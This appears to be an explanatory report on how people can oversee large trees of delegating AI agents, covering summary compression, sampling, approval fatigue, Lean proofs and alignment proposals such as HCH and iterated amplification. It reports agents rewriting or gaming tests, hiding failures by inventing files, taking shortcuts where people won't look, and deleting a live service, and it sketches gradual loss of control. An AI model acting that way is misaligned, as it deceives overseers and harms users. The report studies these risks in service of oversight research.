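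Agents can also learn how to organise themselves. The teams in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) developed their own strategies for assigning roles and sharing information, and averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. Their strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% when given as much computation as the whole team. Extra computation therefore accounts for more than half of the team's gain, and collaboration accounts for the remaining eight points.

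Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to design such organisations for some time. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) now considers organising work "just one more thing AI can learn to do". If so, people may often not know before a job begins which agent will check what.

### Whether better teams are easier to oversee

Better performance can hide worse behaviour. In the sepsis task, programs that missed more patients generally cost less to run, so someone who saw only the average cost would have preferred the more dangerous ones. That person would also have needed to see how many patients each program missed, and to know that the agents had traded missed patients for lower cost.

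Mathematics is a favourable case because a team, a person or a proof checker can often recognise a correct argument once it appears. Across eight benchmarks, Zou found that teams improved most on their best member where they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 is an exact match between the two orderings. When correct reasoning is easier to recognise, a person can also check the team's work more easily.

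Agents may agree without being correct. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) examined over 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Discussion made their answers to mathematics questions more accurate, but it also often moved a group's opinion on political statements to the right. A root agent could report "all subagents agree" in either case, and the person reading the report could not tell which had happened.

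The number of agents is also a problem. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. People also can't count on agents to report problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent in one real incident tried to report or stop the swarm.

Davenport's figure is an opinion, not a measurement, and rests on the assumption that a person has to follow every agent. Good organisation can reduce how much a person has to follow. If a team has a safety document and a safety lead, a person could start by reading that document and the lead's transcript. People can also inspect software agents in a way they can't inspect human organisations. Lattimer and colleagues point out that people can return agents to an earlier state and run them again. An overseer could replay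 a disputed decision with a different reviewer, or without the safety lead, and see whether the outcome changed.

The safety lead is still an agent, and in these experiments it ran on the same model as the coders, so it may share their blind spots. It can also change every file, so its mistakes could do more damage than any other agent's. For both reasons, it is the most useful agent for a person to watch.

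## Can people still understand and check what comes back?

A person following a safety lead, or any other agent, usually starts with its report. In a delegation tree, each parent condenses its subagents' reports before writing its own, so the person at the top reads a summary of summaries.

If every agent writes a 300-word report and every parent has five subagents, each parent condenses 1,500 words to 300, a fifth of the length. In the tree of 156 agents, the 125 leaf agents write 37,500 words and the person reads 300, or one word for every 125 the leaf agents write. When all reports are the same length, this ratio is one in b^d, where b is the number of subagents per parent and d is the depth of the tree. For the tree of 11,111 agents, it is one in 10,000.

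### A true summary and a locked door

Suppose the agent that searches for the couple's rooms finds a guesthouse in Belgrade for day 30. It reports: "Double room, 58 euros, free cancellation. The front door is locked after 23:00 and there are no night staff." The lodging agent writes: "Rooms found for all 41 nights at an average of 64 euros, all with free cancellation." The root agent tells the couple that lodging is arranged for the whole trip and within budget.

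All three reports are true. But the couple's train reaches Belgrade at 23:40, and they find the door locked.

The lodging agent had no reason to mention the door's closing time, which matters only in combination with the train's arrival time. The arrival time belonged to the route agent's branch. When the two branches met at the root, neither report still contained the detail that would have revealed the problem. A longer summary might have included it, but a parent agent can't reliably pick out the important facts if their importance depends on information it doesn't have.

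A correct final result can hide a problem too. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026), Passi and Singh describe a laboratory that tests agents on fruit fly data. One agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

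People can read the full record instead of relying on the summary, but this takes time even for small jobs. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents answered a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are furthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

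### How long it would take to read everything

If a careful reviewer reads 500 lines of code an hour, the rate used earlier for Cursor's change of programming framework, and works 2,000 hours a year, one million lines take one working year and 13 million lines take 13 years. The reading rate is an assumption and is probably too high for dense mathematical code.

The last column of the table shows how many people would have to read eight hours a day, every day, to finish in the time the agents took.

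| Project | Lines | Time the agents took | Reading time for one person | Readers needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal product | 1 million | 5 months | 1 year | 2 |
| Cursor's browser | 1 million | About a week | 1 year | 36 |
| Fermat, 1,000-agent run | 1.9 million | 28.7 hours | 1.9 years | 390 |
| Fermat, August run | 13 million | 11 days | 13 years | 295 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | 43 years | 450 |

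Even at ten times the reading speed, one person would need more than a year to read the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and about 30 people would need the full 11 days.

Until recently, people wrote formal proofs so slowly that reading them was never the main difficulty. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 work-years. The agents produced 13 million lines in 11 days, which would have taken 520 work-years at that pace. Their output is about five times the size of Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines from over 700 contributors.

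The first row of the table is the exception, because two people could have read all the code in OpenAI's internal product as the agents wrote it. But the team had only three engineers for much of that time.

### What a sample can catch

Reading a random sample is much cheaper. If a fraction f of the files in a program is faulty and a reviewer reads n files picked at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty file is about

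1 − (1 − f)^n.

Cursor's browser has about 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would take 100 hours to read 50 of them, chosen at random. If 50 of the 1,000 files were faulty, the reviewer would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only one were faulty, the chance would be 5%, and the reviewer would have to read 950 files to raise it to 95%.

Checking a random sample of files is likely to reveal bad habits that recur throughout the work, such as missing error checks, but it can easily miss a single dangerous mistake. If a reviewer checks 50 of 1,000 files and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 60 of the 1,000 are faulty.

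Some faults show up only when files or reports are compared. The couple could pick the guesthouse report at random and see a normal room at a fair price, or pick the train timetable and see a normal train. They would do better to sample days instead of reports and follow each chosen day through both branches. Checking five of the 42 days this way would give them a 12% chance of picking the night in Belgrade.

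Reviewers can also go straight to the riskiest parts, such as payments, deletions and passwords, which finds the dangers they already have in mind. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that an agent that can predict where people won't look could take shortcuts there. The paper cites research in which agents hid failures from users by inventing files or replacing sources they couldn't open. It is therefore safer to choose at least part of the sample at random, after the agents have finished.

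### Approving one step at a time

Many products instead ask for approval during the work. If each agent in the tree of 156 makes three requests and the person spends 20 seconds on each, that person will make 468 decisions over 2.6 hours, with little time to find out why an agent made any given request. Mitchell and colleagues call the usual result "approval fatigue", where people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention.

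A person can carefully approve each step an agent takes and still miss what the steps do together. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* discusses an agent that deleted and rebuilt the live version of a service to fix one problem, causing a thirteen-hour outage. Nobody had authorised the agent to decide that this was the right fix. According to the article, a log could contain 47 approvals from a user without showing their combined effect.

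Some organisations are dropping human approval even for high-risk AI actions. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports survey results from the software vendor JumpCloud. The share that required a person to review these actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share that let AI systems take them without human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but the shift is large.

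### Teams that stopped reading the code

OpenAI's internal product is an example of how a team can gradually stop reading the code its agents write. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team set out in August 2025 to build software without writing any code by hand. Codex agents wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. In five months they made about 1,500 changes, and the product gained hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

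Each engineer's agents completed an average of 3.5 changes a day. A million lines over 1,500 changes is about 670 lines per change, so each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day to check them all. At 500 lines an hour, that would take 4.7 hours, more than half the working day. People's capacity to check the work became the bottleneck, and the team handed nearly all code review to other agents. Its engineers may review a change but don't have to.

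The engineers still chose priorities, turned users' comments into requirements and checked whether the product worked. For a time they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, because agents copied existing patterns, including bad ones. That took too long as the project grew, so the team wrote its standards down as rules and had agents look for violations. People can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute.

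StrongDM, a company that makes security software, forbids people to write or review code in its "software factory" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Willison, who saw a demonstration, says nobody at the company even looks at the code.

StrongDM first relied on automated tests, but the agents found ways to cheat. If a test only checked whether a function returned "true", an agent could write a function that always did. Agents could also rewrite the tests, which were stored with the code. The team then wrote *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges what share of scenario runs would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs.

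These tests might catch more than a quick reading of the code, since they show what the program does. But they cover only the situations somebody thought to describe. A program could pass every scenario and still contain a security hole that no ordinary user would encounter, which matters a lot for a security company. The judge is itself a model, and in the sepsis experiments extra agent reviewers did not consistently make the result safer.

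Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticises StrongDM for treating human review as an obstacle rather than a safeguard, and argues that existing regulation isn't prepared for software that agents build and test. Neither Lopopolo nor McCarthy reports a fault rate for the finished software, so their accounts show that a team can work without reading code, but not how safe that is.

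### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond people's lack of time, "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities needed to supervise them.

They argue that checking only the final output may be too late, because an agent can do something irreversible while it works. Someone therefore has to follow the work as it happens. That person has to remember the agent's plan, judge each request as an expert would and foresee side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. People cope by using shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

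Over time, people also get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operators use their skills, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency in which they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to spot abnormalities. They are especially concerned about beginners, who may never develop the skills to judge an agent's work.

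When developers train a model, they often treat people's approval as a sign that it did well. A tired person tends to approve whatever reads smoothly, so training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next person even less likely to look closely. In a delegation tree, this would most likely happen in the root agent's report, because that is often all the person reads.

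Much of this evidence comes from other settings, including older kinds of automation, chatbots and essay writing, and some of it is programmers' own accounts of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues predict the training loop but have not tested it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task.

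Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but they say no screen design can make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise. They also reject the idea that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has shown that models will become that reliable.

Passi and Singh place more of the blame on how companies build agents. They argue that to oversee an agent, a person must know what it can and can't do, see clearly what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Builders tend to provide the last of these, often through a pause button or a request for approval, because it is easier to make than a usable account of the work. But a pause button is little help to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones,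 since people relax when things usually go right.

Their fieldwork also includes an encouraging example from another fruit fly task, in which an agent had to work out from video when each leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. Ryo could see at a glance whether the data still looked like a walking fly's, without reading the agent's code.

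The plot could not reveal labels that were all shifted by one video frame, an error an agent could make by confusing programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one. The lines would still alternate and the program would run normally, but each label would describe the wrong moment. Ryo knew of this danger from working with the data. A quick check of this kind requires someone who understands the subject well enough to think of it, and Mitchell and colleagues fear that people will lose this skill.

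### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification avoids many of these problems because fatigue and persuasive writing don't affect a proof checker. If the statement to be proved is written correctly and the checker works, a person can trust any proof it accepts, however long, without reading it.

The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification shows that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, known as the sporadic groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

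Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (26 October 2026) that it had turned the whole proof into Lean. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The result is 43.1 million lines long, and Lean's kernel, the part of the software that decides whether a proof is valid, checked every step.

The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem by a different route.

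These errors matter for any comparison between people and agents because they survived decades in which mathematicians read, taught and relied on the articles. Human review of a very long argument was never as reliable as the word "reviewed" suggests. Here, agents working with a proof checker produced something more trustworthy than the human original.

### Somebody still has to read the statement

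Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

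People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. The definitions that determine the meaning of the classification take up about 5,600 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person could read them in 11 hours, compared with 43 years for the whole proof. Even at a tenth of that speed, reading the definitions would take less than three working weeks.

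Yet people don't always do this smaller job. On 12 November, more than two weeks after Axiom's announcement, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The author considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the classification would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning works less well for a definition that accidentally lets in extra groups, because the resulting statement would be weaker but could still be true.

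A person also has to check that the statement proved in Lean is the one the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the computer had checked the main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

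The written proof can also differ from the one the computer checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluids does not correspond to the accompanying proof in ordinary mathematical language. An agent that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts its version, so it can change the argument. The Lean proof still establishes its theorem, but someone who reads the written version to learn why a fluid can break down may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

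The checking software can have faults, and developers have already had to deal with a bug in Lean that could have let it accept an invalid proof. Running the check can also be difficult. Xena reports that an ordinary machine ran out of memory compiling the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and that Anthropic had to provide access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Outside mathematics, there is often no precise statement of what a job requires. A program could check that the couple's trip costs at most 6,000 euros, reaches Istanbul by day 42 and includes no buses. It could also compare each train's arrival time with the hotel's closing time, if someone had thought to include that check. It could not check whether the couple will enjoy themselves. But when part of a job has exact requirements, a computer can check that part, which leaves people more time for the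 rest.

### Correct but not understood

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected on 11 September 2026 to the way AI companies were using famous problems to test their models. Tao (2026), one of the medallists, posted their declaration online in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want.

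For a long time, people usually had to find new ideas to solve a famous problem. Others then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will break this process, because companies announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. They also argue that AI's ideas will never become fully part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

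Trying to solve a problem can teach something even when the attempt fails. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern that an agent simply supplying the proof would not have taught him: if you take the differences between successive nth powers, then the differences between those, and so on, the numbers eventually all become the same.

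In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that the classification of finite simple groups was already too large for any one person to absorb. Groups of mathematicians may have to interpret AI's proofs together, as they did with that one. The comparison is limited because each of the roughly 100 people who wrote the original classification understood a part of it, while a proof by agents may have no part that any person understood from the start.

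Sanderson (2026) suggests in *If math is more than proof* that universities should give original explanations as much credit as they have given new proofs. This would reward someone for finding out why a 13-million-line proof works. Agents can help with that by shortening proofs. Hales describes a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

A lack of understanding may cause more trouble in software than in mathematics. Once a theorem has a valid proof, nobody has to change it. A program needs changes whenever its users, the law or the systems around it change, and someone who doesn't understand the program will have to ask agents to make those changes. Lopopolo's team organises its code mainly so that agents can follow it, and accepts that the result doesn't always suit human taste. After five months, the team did not know whether the program's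 design would stay coherent over several years.

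## Can a delegation tree be built to carry human judgement?

Years before coding agents had subagents, some researchers were designing delegation trees to keep AI under human control. They worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They expected AI to take on questions too large for anyone to check, such as which of two transit systems a city should build, so they proposed assembling the answer from many small judgements that a person could make.

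### A person who consults copies of herself

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the purest version of this idea in 2016 and republished it as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and a machine that answers subquestions exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who can consult further copies.

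Suppose Ana, the traveller who gets ill on buses, asks how to continue from Belgrade on day 31, a Sunday. The table follows her question to depth two, where the copies answer without help.

| Depth | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How should we get from Belgrade to Istanbul? | Stay until Monday, then go by train through Sofia. |
| 1 | How should we get to Sofia? | Wait for Monday's train. A bus would make me ill. |
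| 2 | Is there a train on Sunday? | No, the next one is on Monday. |
| 2 | What does another night in Belgrade cost? | 58 euros. |
| 1 | If we reach Sofia a day late, can we still be in Istanbul by day 42? | Yes, with six days to spare. |
| 2 | How long do we want in Sofia? | Three nights. |
| 2 | How often do trains leave for Istanbul? | Every night. |

Nobody had to pass down the ban on buses, because every copy is Ana and knows how she feels on them. HCH would therefore prevent the loss of intent that put the couple on a bus. The problem with the guesthouse door would remain, because the copies don't share what they discover. The copy that finds the room still doesn't know when the train arrives.

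At 15 minutes each, the seven copies in the table think for under two hours in total. If the number of copies keeps doubling at each level to depth ten, the tree has 2,047 copies, which think for 512 hours in total. Christiano hoped that such a process could define a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what she would conclude if she could think for much longer.

### Training a model to replace the copies

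No machine can copy Ana, so Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed an approximation called iterated amplification. It repeats three steps:

1. A person answers questions and sends subquestions to several copies of a model. At first the model's answers are useless, so she relies on herself.
2. The model trains to predict the answers that she and her helpers produced together.
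3. The improved model becomes the new helper, and she can now answer somewhat harder questions.

Evan Hubinger's survey *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a person answering questions with access to M.

Suppose the imitation is perfect and the person always asks two subquestions. The first model does the work of one person. The second imitates a person with two such helpers, so it does the work of three, and the third does the work of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. After n rounds, the model does the work of 2^n − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten, though the person only splits one question at a time.

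Training produces a single model and discards the tree. The model may reach its answers by a quite different route, so nobody can trace an answer back through the tree. Hubinger's version compensates by having the person inspect the model, with the model's help, whenever it changes.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the item's position after 20 shuffles, the model can ask where it is after ten, and then where another ten would take it. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question for each problem, whereas training on correct answers needed tens of millions of answers. But a hand-written program produced the splits, so the experiments gave no evidence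 about whether people can split real problems, as the researchers pointed out.

### Helping the person judge

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's work, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to produce work that the second model scores highly. This fails when the person can't tell good work from bad. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, someone would have to read every draft to the end.

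In *recursive* reward modelling, the person first trains simpler agents to summarise a plot, check grammar or trace how a character develops. Their reports help her judge the novel-writing agent. In the next round, the agents she has trained can help her judge work on a harder task.

The person's share of the work shrinks with every round, and the new agent can do badly at anything her helpers overlook. For example, if none of them checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, the agent writing it can produce any ending. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what is missing. They leave open whether small mistakes in one round would grow in the next.

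In iterated amplification, the helpers answer parts of a question, while in recursive reward modelling they help someone judge a finished answer. Both methods assume that a hard question can be split into parts that a person can judge one at a time.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this assumption with people in place of AI. It called the idea *factored cognition*, which meant solving a hard problem through small tasks that make sense to someone who hasn't seen the rest. Ought (2018) describes two web apps for this. Mosaic organised questions into a tree, and Relay let people divide the work however they liked.

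In Relay, each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new. Over 48 hours of combined work, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. One chain of 41 people ended with a one-line bug still in the code, because ten minutes was barely enough to understand what the others had done. The volunteers were new to the game and spread over many puzzles, so practised teams might have done much better.

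In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test of trees. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each backed by quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each rated a single step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, so judges needed to find only one weak step to reject a false claim.

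Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method classified 34 of 49 claims (69%) correctly. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and a different mark cut accuracy to 55%. A single level of argument reached 65%, too close to 69% to show that the second level helped.

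The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had finished college, but no short quotation did. Judges also tended not to notice missing evidence. In Ought's closer analysis, this contributed to eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted.

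Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the results were fragile. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had thought larger experiments were necessary because most of the early participants already knew the research. Ought later turned to language models and built Elicit, a research assistant based on the same idea.

### What might not survive the splitting

Engineers often object that some understanding can't be divided among people. A team building a laser instrument may find that the best fix for a laser problem is a change to the software, which only someone who understands both will think of. Ten engineers cope by constantly explaining things to one another, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each might make no progress.

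Christiano and colleagues reply that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model together do even slightly better than one, the model can learn from the difference, and the next round starts with a better model. The trained model is also free to treat a problem as a whole. This is a good answer to the worry that the method won't produce a capable model. It is less reassuring about oversight, because a person can't judge the parts of the work if the model no longer divides it into parts.

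Splitting can also leave parts that are still matters of opinion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers people who must decide whether a new AI agent is safe. They might face the subquestion of how much an experiment on a different model reveals about whether the new agent is scheming, and misjudging that could invalidate the whole assessment. The assessors may also become too confident if they count several experiments as independent when they share a flaw. The paper still considers splitting worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

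Manipulation could spread through a tree even if nobody intends it. Suppose a copy of Ana at depth six, asked about hotel prices, becomes convinced of some alarming theory and replies that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to hear it. If the argument is gripping, the copy above passes it on. In a tree with thousands of copies, many copies send such messages, and the ones that reach the top are the hardest to ignore, whether or not they are true.

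Christiano and colleagues expect copies of a model to be easier to organise than employees, because the copies have no rival interests. That would remove office politics, but a persuasive mistake would still have an advantage over a dull truth. Training agents to look for one another's mistakes might help, as might checking answers against real-world results where possible.

Even perfect imitation at every node would not guarantee a good final answer. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that more than one machine may fit the definition of HCH. If a text were so persuasive that everyone who read it repeated it, a machine that answered every question with that text would be answering exactly as its user would, so it would count as HCH. Setting a maximum depth removes the circularity, because the copies at the bottom have no machine to consult, but it does not make the copies take responsibility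 for the final answer. In the sepsis experiments, coders that each did a reasonable job on their own module still produced a dangerous program.

### Where the human judgement goes today

Current products have the shape of these proposals but put people in a different place.

| | Who splits the task? | Who handles the parts? | Where does human judgement enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | The person | Copies of the person | At every node |
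| Iterated amplification | The person, or a model that has learned from her splits | A model that imitates the person and her helpers | In the training examples of how to split and combine |
| Recursive reward modelling | The person, who splits up the judging | Agents that she trained earlier | In the feedback for every round of training |
| Current products | A parent agent | Subagents | In the first request, and in any approvals |

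Leike and colleagues compare their method to a company in which the user "plugs into every part of the hierarchy". She teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate employees, and instructs the chief executive. With today's agents, she usually instructs only the chief executive.

Subagents carry some human judgement because developers train models partly on people's feedback, but that feedback comes from many strangers, not from Ana. Recursive Agent Optimization, the method that trains every agent in a tree to delegate, closely resembles iterated amplification, except that a program or another model decides whether each subtask succeeded. Training therefore never uses a person's view of how to divide a task well. Approval requests also cover agents lower in the tree, but each concerns a single action and comes after a parent agent has divided up the job.

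### Does splitting help people judge?

Researchers have recently tested parts of these proposals in studies of *scalable oversight*, ways to supervise AI on work that people can't check unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged a model's answers with structured help. Overall, they did no better than people who simply consulted the model.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into about nine subtasks each. The model answered those it was confident about, sent the rest, about a fifth, to people, and then combined everything into a final answer. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that need a web search, but accuracy fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The individual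 figures are rough because the comparison used 122 questions from eight tests.

The method did not improve detection of deceptive AI behaviour, for a reason relevant to any delegation tree. When given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something, the model split up the conversation's topic. People received subtasks about gardening advice, for example, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so they could have judged every part correctly without considering the question they were meant to answer.

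*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 416 people and 3,957 items, many of them safety tasks such as recognising a dangerous plan. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each item into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could change. People's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items where Gemini's own answer was wrong. The overall gain came from people agreeing with Gemini more often, including when it was wrong.

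The pre-filled answers may explain much of this. The tree had places for human judgement, but on questions about different cultures Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left none for the person. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to conditions in a way that proves cause and effect. They suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing the model's, or showing evidence without a verdict.

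Splitting a judgement into parts worked better in court reviews of default judgments, which are rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. Before such a ruling, staff must check that the case meets a series of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps them go through these one by one. People became faster and more accurate, and although they sometimes relied on the assistant too much, they still caught most of its mistakes. Legal procedure already defined the parts, so a model could not split the question in a way that left out what mattered, and a person could settle each part by looking in the case file.

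Few jobs come with such a list, but people can help write one. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had a model turn a vague request for a website into a tree of decisions. At each leaf, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know", and the model revises the rest of the tree to fit. The model writes the specification only after this process. With GPT-5, specifications met 67% of the user's actual requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was smaller, from 57% to 62%.

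Of these systems, this one comes closest to putting a person's judgement at every node. The evidence is limited, because another model played the user in the main tests. The only real user was a non-expert who worked through ten cases, and the specifications again improved as that person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that the method could amplify an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes the questions that follow.

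A tree like this might have asked the couple what to do on days without trains, and offered a bus, an extra night or a detour. Ana would have ruled out the bus immediately. But the model would have had to produce the question before the work began, and the route agent's subagent found that there was no Sunday train only while planning. To use Ana's judgement then, the subagent would have had to stop and ask.

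## How could nested delegation end in people losing control?

When a subagent stops to ask Ana about a bus, she spends a minute answering and may avoid a miserable day. A company running thousands of agents all year has a strong financial reason to eliminate such pauses. Most accounts of people losing control through delegation start with ordinary savings of this kind, and several more steps must follow before a catastrophe.

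Imagine a tour operator that hands the planning of 2,000 trips a season to delegation trees. Things could go wrong in five steps:

1. Delegating is cheaper and faster than supervising. The agents plan the whole season in a weekend, but checking the plans would take the staff months.
2. People stop reading the intermediate work. The staff watch prices and customer ratings and no longer open the timetables.
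3. Later work builds on outputs that nobody understands. Agents use this year's timetables to negotiate next year's hotel contracts.
4. Stopping or reversing the work becomes expensive. The planners who knew the routes have left, and the contracts run for three years.
5. Mistakes, badly chosen aims or gradual drift go uncorrected. The agents now favour whatever earns a high rating on the day of booking, and nobody notices or can afford to change it.

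If one tour operator reaches this state, the result is a badly run business. People would lose control in the sense that worries alignment researchers only if they reached step 5 across much of the economy, or in systems they can't do without, such as armies and power grids. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar danger to the UN Security Council in September 2026. He fears that AI will move so fast that "people can no longer follow what's happening or intervene when needed", according to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026).

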